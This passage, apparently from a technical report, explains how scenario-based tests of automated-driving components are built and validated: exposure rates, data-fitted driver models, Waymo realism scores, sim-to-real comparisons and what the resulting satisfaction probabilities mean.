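| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Stopped vehicle beyond a bend | 0.001 | 1 in 20 | 50 |

The component does worst with stopped vehicles, where it passes only 95% of runs, but hard braking causes twice as many failures. The total is 170 failures per million hours, or about one every 5,900 hours. If a car cuts in and then brakes hard, the tester must count the event under only one heading, or the total will be too high.

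Exposure is hardest to estimate for rare events. If the figure for stopped vehicles came from three occurrences in 3,000 hours of recordings, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.0002 to 0.0029 per hour. Stopped vehicles could then contribute from 10 to 146 failures per million hours, even if the 1-in-20 failure probability were exactly right.

The event rate and the fitted density must describe the same events. Suppose the recordings contain five lane changes per hour into the space ahead, but only two of them leave a gap under 50 metres. If the tester fits the density to the close ones but multiplies the resulting failure probability by five rather than two, the estimated failure rate will be 2.5 times too high.

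De Gelder and Op den Camp use exposure to define "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase in UN Regulation No. 157. They choose a parameter range so that cut-ins outside it occur no more often than a chosen hourly rate. If there are two cut-ins per hour and at most one per 1,000 hours may fall outside the range, the range must contain 99.95% of cut-ins. Under the same limit, the range for a less frequent scenario can contain a smaller percentage.

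### Rain on the weather map and rain on the road

The prior for rain depends on whether it measures the share of days with rain or the share of time it is raining, although decades of weather station records should make it one of the easier priors to fit. Phoenix, Arizona, has measurable rain on roughly 30 days a year, or 8% of days. If it rained for three hours on each of those days, it would be raining 1% of the time. The share of time with a wet road would be somewhere between the two, because a road takes a while to dry.

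A driving test needs the share of driving that takes place in rain. Let r be the share of hours with rain, and let k be the amount of driving in a rainy hour compared with a dry one. The share of driving in rain is

rk / (rk + 1 − r).

Suppose it rains 20% of the time in a coastal city and people drive 15% less when it does. Rain then accounts for 17.5% of driving. The braking component from the first section passes 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones. Its overall pass rate is 98.92% using the weather station's figure of 20% and 99.04% using the 17.5% share of driving, so it meets a 99% requirement only with the second figure.

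A fleet's logs give its exposure directly, but they also reflect the operator's decisions. If a taxi company keeps its cars in the depot during storms, a prior fitted to its logs gives storms a probability of zero, which is correct until the company changes its policy. Light rain could increase the amount a taxi fleet drives, since people who would otherwise walk may call a car.

Weather also affects the other priors. Drone operators generally avoid rain and strong wind, so gaps between vehicles measured from a drone come mostly from fine days. A program that uses these gaps would have drivers follow each other as closely in heavy rain as in dry weather, even if it simulated rain at the right frequency. The tester needs a separate source for wet-weather speeds and gaps, such as sensors in the road surface.

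### Scripted drivers and fitted drivers

The simplest way to model other drivers is a script with random parameters, such as the one for the braking driver in the second section. A tester can fit those parameters to recordings, but more data won't add a behaviour the script lacks, such as a lane change.

Driver models from traffic engineering are more flexible. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a car's acceleration is

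a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is its maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed the driver wants, s the gap ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration falls off as v approaches v₀. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when the gap gets too small. A tester can fit v₀ and the other constants to each recorded driver and use the spread of fitted values as a prior over drivers.

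Engineers built most models of human driving to study traffic flow. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, warn that these models do not match the distribution of real driving behaviour and can bias a safety test. A model could correctly predict how many cars pass per hour but include no drivers who follow too closely.

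### Learned drivers in 2018 and 2023

A neural network can learn driving behaviour from recordings instead of following a formula. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues trained several networks to imitate drivers in a public dataset of motorway traffic in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so each draw gives a slightly different driving style. Each run apparently uses a single draw for all five surrounding cars, which would make them all cautious or all aggressive.

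A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave an estimate of 12.4 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 3.1. A cross-entropy search with importance weights gave 19.8 per million from 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 8.9. The two estimates are consistent.

O'Kelly and colleagues took only the driving behaviour from data and chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves. The speeds follow a hump-shaped curve between 10 and 20 metres per second, which puts 2.8% of cars above 19 metres per second, compared with 10% under a uniform distribution. Their search produced more dangerous runs partly by making the cars behind the tested one 20% faster, so the result depends on a part of the prior that was not fitted to data. Their framework allows for random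 weather, but the experiment's list of random quantities does not include it.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) models a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors track every vehicle. Its network predicts a joint distribution over all vehicles' next actions. It was accurate for normal driving but produced too many crashes, because the recordings contain very few dangerous moments to learn from.

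Yan and colleagues' traffic simulation includes a module that checks for imminent conflicts. The module usually replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, but with some probability it allows the dangerous action. They calibrated that probability to real crash statistics, including police reports from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 simulated hours at a roundabout, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

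The crash statistics were a target of the calibration, so this close match is not an independent test. The speeds and yielding distances also matched the recordings well, and they are better evidence that the network learned how people drive. A tester would need enough crash reports from a new site to use the same method there. When Yan and colleagues extended their model to a small road network, they used traffic from another simulator as the ground truth, so that experiment does not show how well the method reproduces a real network.

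### Waymo's realism score

Researchers often compare learned traffic models using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the driverless-taxi company Waymo set up in 2023. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant receives a map and one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software measures features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a vehicle collides or runs a red light. For each feature, it estimates a distribution from the 32 versions and calculates the probability of the recorded behaviour under that distribution. The realism score is a weighted average of the results for each feature.

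*TrajTok* (2025) gives the leading scores in the 2025 challenge as 0.7855 for the model SMART-R1 and 0.7852 for TrajTok itself. Waymo's *Challenges* states that there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) compare models in *AutoWorld*, and their own came first with 0.7865. The lowest scores in the table below come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

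| Traffic model | How it works | Realism score, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| CNeVA | learned from recordings, with adjustable driving styles | 0.7145 |
| SMART | predicts each vehicle's next short movement | 0.7814 |
| SMART-R1 | SMART with further training by trial and error | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | adds a prediction of future laser-scanner data | 0.7865 |

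AutoWorld includes a world model, a network that learns from unlabelled laser scans to predict which parts of the scene will be occupied. A second network uses that prediction to move the vehicles. This helps when the recorded tracks omit the reason for a driver's action, such as a blind corner.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. SUMO scored 0.653 under the 2024 version of the metrics, lower than the 0.7511 scored by a version of SMART, a data-driven model.

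To give these scores reference points, Cornelisse scored the recorded movements against themselves in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On a set of recordings without collisions or off-road driving, this perfect copy scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.454. The best models are therefore probably close to the maximum, although the maximum may be different on Waymo's full test set.

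### Realism scores and rare behaviour

A high score shows that a model reproduces ordinary driving over eight seconds, but it is poor evidence about rare behaviour. Waymo's 44,920 test recordings contain about 100 hours of traffic to predict. Yan and colleagues give the average human crash rate as about one per million miles. At 30 miles per hour, with 20 moving cars in every scene, those 100 hours would contain about 0.06 crashes.

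The recordings nevertheless contain many apparent collisions. In a sample of 5,000 training recordings, Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of vehicle tracks and off-road driving in 16.3%, and attributes almost all the collisions to labelling errors. Collisions and off-road driving make up half of the realism score. Cornelisse also scored a copy of the recorded driving with every collision and off-road event removed. It scored 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

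Collisions are also about three times as common in learned traffic as in the recordings. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions in 5.2% of replayed scenes and in 15% to 16% of scenes simulated by three leading models. In one of these models, CAT-K, 3.4% of moving vehicles collided. A tested car that collided as often as these vehicles would satisfy a no-collision contract in only 96.6% of runs lasting a few seconds.

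Wang and colleagues added a second network that steers CAT-K away from bad moves. This reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that the score rewards imitating the logs, including their flaws. That can explain only part of the drop, because the score for speed and acceleration also fell, from 0.459 to 0.342. However, on a separate measure covering all moving vehicles, the distribution of speeds matched the recordings slightly better.

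*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also found that a model can be more realistic but less safe. A version of SMART had the highest realism score in the paper's comparison, 0.755, but collided more often than models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

The realism score averages the behaviour that matters for the contract with everything else, so a tester using a learned traffic model as a prior should measure that behaviour separately, such as how often drivers brake hard or leave short gaps.

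### The same planner in different traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests several planners, the components that decide where a car drives, in different kinds of simulated traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The table gives the average scores of two planners on the same 1,000 randomly chosen recordings.

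| Surrounding traffic | Rule-based planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Replayed recordings | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Learned drivers, aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Learned drivers, cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 |

The rule-based planner does better than the learned one in the first three kinds of traffic and worse in the other two. It cannot change lanes, so in cautious traffic it probably gets stuck behind slow cars and misses its goal. A company that tested only with the Intelligent Driver Model would choose the rule-based planner, while a company that used the cautious drivers would choose the learned planner.

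Replaying the recordings preserves what real drivers did, but the replayed cars can't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it.

### Which fleet, which city and which year

Every recording comes from a particular place, time and set of sensors. A recording made by a car's own sensors misses whatever is out of range or behind other vehicles. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't see. The log contains the braking but not the obstacle, so a model trained on it may learn to brake for no reason.

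Publishers of driving data also select which recordings to release. Waymo chose the recordings in its motion dataset partly for the interactions they contain, so even a random sample of them has more merging and yielding than ordinary driving.

Location can matter even more. The Ann Arbor roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Its 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometres are almost 200 times the national average of about one per million miles. A prior fitted there would greatly overestimate the crash risk on a quiet road.

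Crash counts are hard to compare without knowing how far the vehicles drove. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, with 254 in San Francisco and 74 in Austin. The difference may only mean that Waymo drives more in San Francisco. The paper uses an estimated total of 100 to 130 million miles to calculate 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles, although 648 crashes over that distance would give 5.0 to 6.5.

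Recordings also go out of date. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted their driver models to I-80 traffic recorded in 2005, before smartphones were common and before many cars could brake automatically. Drivers' reaction times and following distances may have changed since then, and a tester can't correct for this without newer recordings.

### When the other cars are automated too

Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an automated car, and that their model might need to account for this. For example, if an automated car leaves 40 metres to the car in front where a person would leave 20, other drivers might cut in four times an hour instead of twice. Each cut-in would be less dangerous, but failures per hour would rise unless the probability of failure per cut-in fell by at least half. Recordings of human drivers cannot be used to estimate the new cut-in rate, because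 nobody in them was responding to an automated car.

The traffic will change again as more of the surrounding cars become automated. A software update can alter the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, much faster than human habits change. The 648 Waymo crashes already involve three software versions in less than a year.

Distelzweig and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar traffic can lower a planner's score substantially. On 1,000 recordings selected for difficult interactions, the learned planner scored 59.5 among drivers trained the same way it was, but 45.1 among Intelligent Driver Model cars. A company whose cars learned by driving among copies of themselves could see a similar drop when those cars meet another company's.

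### Filling in the tails

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a tail from limited data. The tester chooses a high threshold u and looks only at values above it. Under mild conditions, the amount z by which a value exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, for which

P(excess > z) = (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ).

β sets the scale and γ sets the shape of the tail. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/β). A positive γ gives a heavier tail, and a negative γ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value. De Gelder and Op den Camp use this distribution to set the upper limit of a foreseeable range.

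Suppose 1% of drivers who cut in then brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, and β is 1. The share who brake harder than 8 is 0.010% if γ is −0.2, 0.050% if γ is 0 and 0.095% if γ is 0.2. Physics can help choose γ. With γ at −0.2, nobody brakes harder than 10 metres per second squared, which is about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

The data alone often aren't enough to determine γ. The top 1% of 2,916 cut-ins contains only 29 events, which would give γ a standard error of about 0.19. Any value from −0.2 to 0.2 is then plausible, and across that range the probability of very hard braking varies by a factor of nine. The method is also simplest for one quantity at a time, but many failures come from a combination, such as a fairly short gap and a fairly large difference in speed.

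Pooling recordings provides more extreme events. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan driving programme. An event that happens in one of 10,000 cut-ins would appear about 41 times in a dataset of that size, but a dataset of 2,916 would have a 75% chance of missing it. However, pooled data mix places and years. One compromise is to take the frequency of cut-ins from local recordings and use the larger dataset only for the shape of the tail, which assumes that extreme drivers are similar in both places.

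Testers can also deliberately collect or simulate more of the difficult cases, as long as they record how much they oversample them. If a fleet stores every hard-braking event but only 1% of other events, each of the others it stores should count 100 times when the tester fits the prior. Testers can use the same kind of weighting when they choose which tests to run. Distelzweig and colleagues' difficult set contains the 1,000 most interactive of about 44,000 recordings. A tester could run those more often than the rest, then give the difficult set a weight of 2.3% in the final score.

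*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that deliberately difficult traffic sped up the estimation of accident rates by several orders of magnitude, at the same accuracy. But the weights that correct for such traffic are calculated from the fitted density, so any error in the density's tail carries over into the weights. De Gelder and colleagues used importance weights with both of their densities, and the collision probabilities still differed by a factor of about 40.

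## Checking a scenario program against real data and a test track

A program whose priors come from recordings can still give the wrong satisfaction probability for two reasons. It may produce situations in the wrong proportions (distribution error), or the simulator may compute the wrong outcome for a situation (simulator error), perhaps because it models the sensors or tyres badly.

### Two errors that can cancel

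As before, D(e) is the probability of e under the program and q(e) is the chance of passing it in the simulator, but e now includes the behaviour of other road users as well as the starting scene. D′(e) and q′(e) are the same quantities on the road. The simulated satisfaction probability P then differs from the real one, P′, by

P − P′ = Σ D(e) · [q(e) − q′(e)] + Σ [D(e) − D′(e)] · q′(e).

The first sum is the simulator error and the second is the distribution error. The table gives an invented example for the braking component, in a simulator that does not model slippery tyres.

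| | Program and simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with rain | 20% | 4% |
| Pass rate in dry runs | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Pass rate in rainy runs | 99% | 95% |
| Satisfaction probability | 99.72% | 99.70% |

The simulator error raises the score by 0.80 percentage points, and the excess rain lowers it by 0.78. A company that compared only the totals would think its simulation was almost perfect. If it then corrected only the share of rain, the score would rise to 99.86%, further from the true value than before.

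Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose comparing overall failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones. They would accept the simulator if the two rates were very probably within two percentage points of each other, but in this example the probability is too low. They note that similar rates can come from very different failures, and that when failures are rare, a small road sample usually contains none.

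Running the same situations in both places is more informative. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to correct a large number of simulated runs. The simplest form of the estimate is the average simulated result plus the average difference between road and simulator in the paired runs. This removes simulator error, but only if all the situations come from the deployment distribution. In the rain example, drawing the extra simulated runs from the program would give 99.56% instead of 99.70%, however many runs the company added.

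### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical runs of a single Scenic program. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. They tested it at GoMentum Station in California, after building a detailed copy of the site's streets in the LGSVL simulator.

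In the program, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway, then walks on. The starting positions and the walking speed are fixed. The program draws three values uniformly: a delay of 7 to 15 seconds before the pedestrian sets off, a walking distance of 4 to 7 metres before the pause, and a pause of 1 to 3 seconds. The contract requires the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre.

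VerifAI drew 1,294 cases from the program, and 2% of them violated the contract in simulation. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results and picked seven cases by eye. They skipped a group of unsafe cases with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the test and another half day on about 25 runs.

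| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, surrounded by safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Runs on the track matched the simulator's result 62.5% of the time for the unsafe cases, including one collision, and 93.3% of the time for the safe ones. These are early results from a very small sample. Even if repeated runs of one case were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones.

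The second percentage matters more for a satisfaction probability, because 98% of the simulated cases were safe. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 cases, the car would violate the contract in 7.8% of them instead of 2%, and most of the violations would come from cases that were safe in simulation. The 7.8% figure is probably too high, since ten of the fifteen runs used for the second percentage were of cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones, but the data don't rule it out.

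### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

In the worst mismatch, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one track run of the same case. Five track runs of another case gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Some of this variation came from the test equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes, including GPS errors in the car's starting position, imperfect physics, unrealistic sensor data and differences between the computers that ran Apollo. They did not trace each mismatch to one of these.

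To reduce the effect of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation in position or timing. The average distance between track and simulation was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. They conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

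They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it alternated between yielding and trying to pass.

The experiment cannot reveal errors in the program's distribution, because the track runs used cases taken from the program. Fremont and colleagues give no data on how long real pedestrians hesitate, so the 2% figure depends on the ranges they chose.

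### Physical tests since 2020

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems on a difficult obstacle course. A camera-based neural network failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. A system using a laser depth sensor passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight real ones. When they gave the second system the true obstacle positions, it passed every run in both settings, so its failures on the real track came from perception.

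The real car was also driven with virtual objects inserted into its sensor data. This mixed-reality test reproduced the real failure rate in every scenario tried, but each rate came from only three to eight runs.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 120 tests of a small wheeled robot in simulation and on the physical robot. The table compares these tests with the 2020 track runs.

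| | Simulated failures that also failed physically | Simulated passes that also passed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a track, 2020 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Wheeled robot, 2026 | 58 of 61 (95%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |

The robot's simulator was excellent for finding faults, since almost every simulated failure also occurred physically. It would have been poor for estimating a satisfaction probability, because the robot passed 49% of the tests in simulation and only 28% physically. Agreement rates from one system evidently cannot be assumed to hold for another.

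*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Even those measures do not show which differences change a test's verdict. For example, more realistic camera images may leave the number of false passes unchanged.

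### Searching recordings with a scenario program

Checking against recorded data costs less than testing on a track. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses a Scenic program as a search query over labelled images. If a detector misses pedestrians in simulated images of a scenario, a tester can retrieve real images of that scenario and check whether the detector misses pedestrians in those too.

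A label lists the position, heading and type of each object in an image. It matches a program if the program could generate that scene, meaning that the scene has a probability density above zero. The image may contain extra objects. Suppose the program places a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of `ego` and requires it to be outside any intersection. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It pairs each object in the program with a labelled object.
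2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. The position of `ego` comes before that of the other car.
3. It turns each feature into a formula, such as "the distance is between 4 and 10 metres". A solver for arithmetic constraints then determines whether the labelled value is possible. If it is, the algorithm fixes that value and moves on.
4. It checks the `require` statements. If any step fails, it tries another pairing.

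Checking features one at a time keeps the formulas small, but features that share a hidden random value have to be checked together. For example, if the program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb, the solver must find one spot that fits both.

Kim and colleagues sketch a proof that the algorithm returns "yes" exactly when the label matches, provided the solver is correct. The algorithm supports most of Scenic's built-in syntax for static scenes, but not features such as importing outside Python libraries.

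They tested the search on 700 images of Boston from the public nuScenes dataset and asked three people to do the same task. The table counts only the images that all three chose.

| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| `ego` driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
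| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image the people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of those 20 were correct. The other eight came from wrong labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the pavement beside it.

The five searches took between 7 and 40 minutes each, and at least 68 minutes in total, while a person needed about an hour. Search time also grows exponentially with the number of objects. For example, eight objects can be paired with eight labels in 40,320 ways.

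These experiments tested only the search. Kim and colleagues did not compare a detector's performance on the matching real and simulated images. Such a comparison would need to account for differences between the two distributions. Suppose a program places pedestrians uniformly between 10 and 30 metres away, and a detector misses 2% of those closer than 20 metres and 10% of the others, in real and simulated images alike. It would miss 6% overall in simulation. If 80% of the matching real images showed a pedestrian closer than 20 metres, it would miss only 3.6% in those images. The simulator would look inaccurate even though the whole difference was distribution error. Comparing the miss rates separately for near and far pedestrians would avoid this mistake.

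### From single images to video

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to behaviour over time. Its labels also include what each road user is doing at each step, such as following a lane or turning left. The algorithm translates each behaviour in the program into a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It then steps through the recording and keeps only the states that fit the labels. The recording matches if at least one state remains for every road user throughout a window of chosen length.

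On 20 short videos, the algorithm was right 16 times. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were right 12 and 9 times, though both are long out of date. The algorithm's errors again came from the labels. In one video, a car turned left while its label switched between a left and a right turn. The search time grew in proportion to the length of the recording, but a search with eight objects exceeded its ten-second limit.

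Both versions of the search also ignore features that the labels do not include. The nuScenes labels in the 2021 experiment did not include weather, so a program for rainy scenes would also have matched dry ones. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) addresses this by using an AI model to add features such as weather to the recordings. The paper specifies scenarios in temporal logic instead of Scenic.

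### Possible scenes and their frequencies

A match shows that a program can produce a scene, but not that it produces such scenes often enough. A program with rain in 1% of its scenes matches the same recordings as an otherwise identical program with rain in 99%, because the search compares the recordings only with the program's support, the set of scenes with a density above zero.

This set can be much larger than the author intended. One of Kim and colleagues' programs places a car to the left at a distance of `Normal(2, 0.1)` metres. A normal distribution has nonzero density everywhere, so the algorithm translates `Normal` into no constraint. A car 5 metres to the left would match, although that distance is 30 standard deviations from the mean and the program would almost never generate it. The 2021 paper leaves searches that account for probability to future work, and the 2025 version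 replaces every random choice with the set of its possible results.

Finding no match is also weak evidence. The search found no cut-ins among the 700 images, but even if those images were independent random samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the frequency of cut-ins would be 0.43%. A recording that should be covered but matches no program is more informative, because it shows that the tests omit something that happens on the road.

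### A test of the frequencies

To test the program's probabilities, a tester could divide its scenes into a few categories and compare each category's share with its share in recordings. On a straight highway, the braking program from the second section has rain in 20% of scenes and speeds above 20 metres per second in 18.75%, independently of each other. The table compares the program with 400 invented recordings, all of which match it.

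| Situation | Program's share | Expected recordings | Actual recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, up to 20 m/s | 65% | 260 | 262 |
| Dry, above 20 m/s | 15% | 60 | 90 |
| Rain, up to 20 m/s | 16.25% | 65 | 46 |
| Rain, above 20 m/s | 3.75% | 15 | 2 |

The chi-squared test measures the overall disagreement. For each row, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to 31.8. If the program's shares were right, a sum above 11.3 would occur 1% of the time, and a sum of 31.8 or more would occur less than once in a million.

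The table also shows what to change. Rain makes up 12% of the recordings, not 20%. Cars exceed 20 metres per second in 26% of dry recordings but only 4% of rainy ones, so the program needs to make speed depend on weather. After correcting the priors, the tester should repeat the test on new recordings, because the program will have been adjusted to match the old ones.

The error can change the score considerably. If a component passes 90% of fast, rainy runs and 99.9% of all others, it scores 99.53% with the program's shares and 99.85% with the recorded ones.

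The test works only if the recordings are a random sample of the driving that the program is meant to model. A dataset chosen for interesting events would make a correct program look wrong. The recordings should also be independent, since 400 frames from one rainy drive amount to little more than a single observation of the weather. In the 2021 experiment, 8 of the 58 images that matched the first scenario were matched by mistake because of label errors, and errors at that rate could noticeably distort the smaller categories.

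A program can pass this test and still be wrong about rare situations. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the program's scenes but 0.2% of real ones, 400 recordings would contain 0.8 examples on average where the program predicts 0.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 recordings, the tester would find about 20 examples where the program predicts 10. If the program were right, a count that high would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

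## What the resulting probability means

The imagined braking regulation from the first section requires a vehicle to keep more than x metres from the car in front in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. Vin and colleagues tested a simplified braking system against a contract of this form, and their best result had x = 5, y = 94.59 and z = 99.8%. The cases are runs of a Scenic program called `highway.scenic`. But the contract assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, about 19 kilometres per hour, so any run in which either car goes faster satisfies it automatically. A regulator who saw only the three numbers and the program's name could think they describe motorway traffic.

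The rule's wording would allow that mistake, because "case" could mean a journey, an hour, a kilometre or an occasion when the car in front brakes. A manufacturer could meet or fail the rule depending on which of these it counted and how often each kind of case occurred in its test. The rule has a definite meaning only once it names a distribution, and even then people can use the resulting number to make quite different claims.

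### Four readings of one number

Suppose the braking component passes all 4,603 runs of a program for city driving. The Clopper-Pearson bound at 99% confidence is then 99.9%.

| Reading | What somebody asserts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the program | At least 99.9% of runs of this program in this simulator satisfy the contract | The runs were independent, and the tester fixed their number in advance and checked them correctly |
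| Forecast | At least 99.9% of such situations on the road will satisfy the contract | In addition, the program and the simulator match the road, and the component stays the same |
| Degree of belief | It is reasonable to be at least 99.9% sure that the component will pass in the next situation | The program and the simulator express what the person believes about the road |
| Score | The new version is better than the old one, which scored 99.5% | Both versions took the same test |

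The first reading is the only one that Vin and colleagues prove, since they describe their method as sound for the simulated system. Under this reading, a second laboratory with the same files can check the result. Fremont and colleagues describe a program as a specification of the environments in which a system should work with high probability. If a regulator adopted one program as the official test, the first reading could also settle whether a manufacturer had complied with the rule. The manufacturer would not need to forecast anything, much as a car can pass a laboratory emissions test whatever its owner's driving habits.

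An insurer could use a forecast to set premiums, and a fleet operator who expects a million such situations a year could use it to plan for up to about 1,000 violations.

A degree of belief looks like a forecast but can differ greatly from one. Suppose a company has not decided whether to launch in a coastal city, where 40% of driving takes place in rain, or in a desert city with almost none. It considers both equally likely, so it writes a program with 20% rain. The braking component from the first section passes 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones, so it scores 98.92%, which is the right degree of belief about a single future run. But the pass rate will be 97.94% on the coast or about 99.9% in the desert. Over 10,000 runs, the company should expect about 206 failures on the coast or about 10 in the desert, rather than the 108 implied by the score.

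*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that much of the uncertainty about safety claims comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will probably remain part of them. In ScenicProver, a user can enter such a judgement directly by assuming that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence. The tool then treats the assumption like a test result.

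The 94.59% depends on an assumption of this kind. Vin and colleagues' tool calculated a bound of 95.59% for the distance sensing, using simulations and the sensor manufacturers' guarantees. For the brakes, they assumed that full braking slows the car as intended with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, because outside tests could establish this. The tool adds the two possible failure rates, 4.41% and 1%, and subtracts the total from 100%. It also multiplies the two confidence levels of 99.9% to get 99.8%, although only one comes from a sample. Someone who doubts the brake assumption has no reason to accept the combined figure.

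Comparing two versions of a system needs the weakest assumptions, because many errors in the scenario program affect both versions equally. The comparison is more precise if both versions face the same scenes, which Scenic can save for reuse. But the version that scores better on the test may not be better on the road. For example, the ranking of the rule-based and learned planners in the section on recorded traffic reversed when the surrounding drivers changed. A new version is guaranteed to rank at least as high as the old one under any mix of situations only if it does at least as well in each of them.

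### From the simulator to the road

To turn the test result into a forecast, somebody has to accept four premises:

1. The tested runs are independent draws from the program distribution.
2. The program distribution matches the deployment distribution.
3. In any given situation, the simulated component passes as often as the real one would.
4. The component on the road is the one that the tester examined.

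If all four hold, the component will satisfy its contract in at least 99.9% of real situations, with 99% confidence.

A reviewer can check the first premise by reading the test script. That premise fails if an active sampler chose the scenes or if the script left out rejected runs that the forecast should cover. The third premise fails if the simulator has errors, which track tests can reveal.

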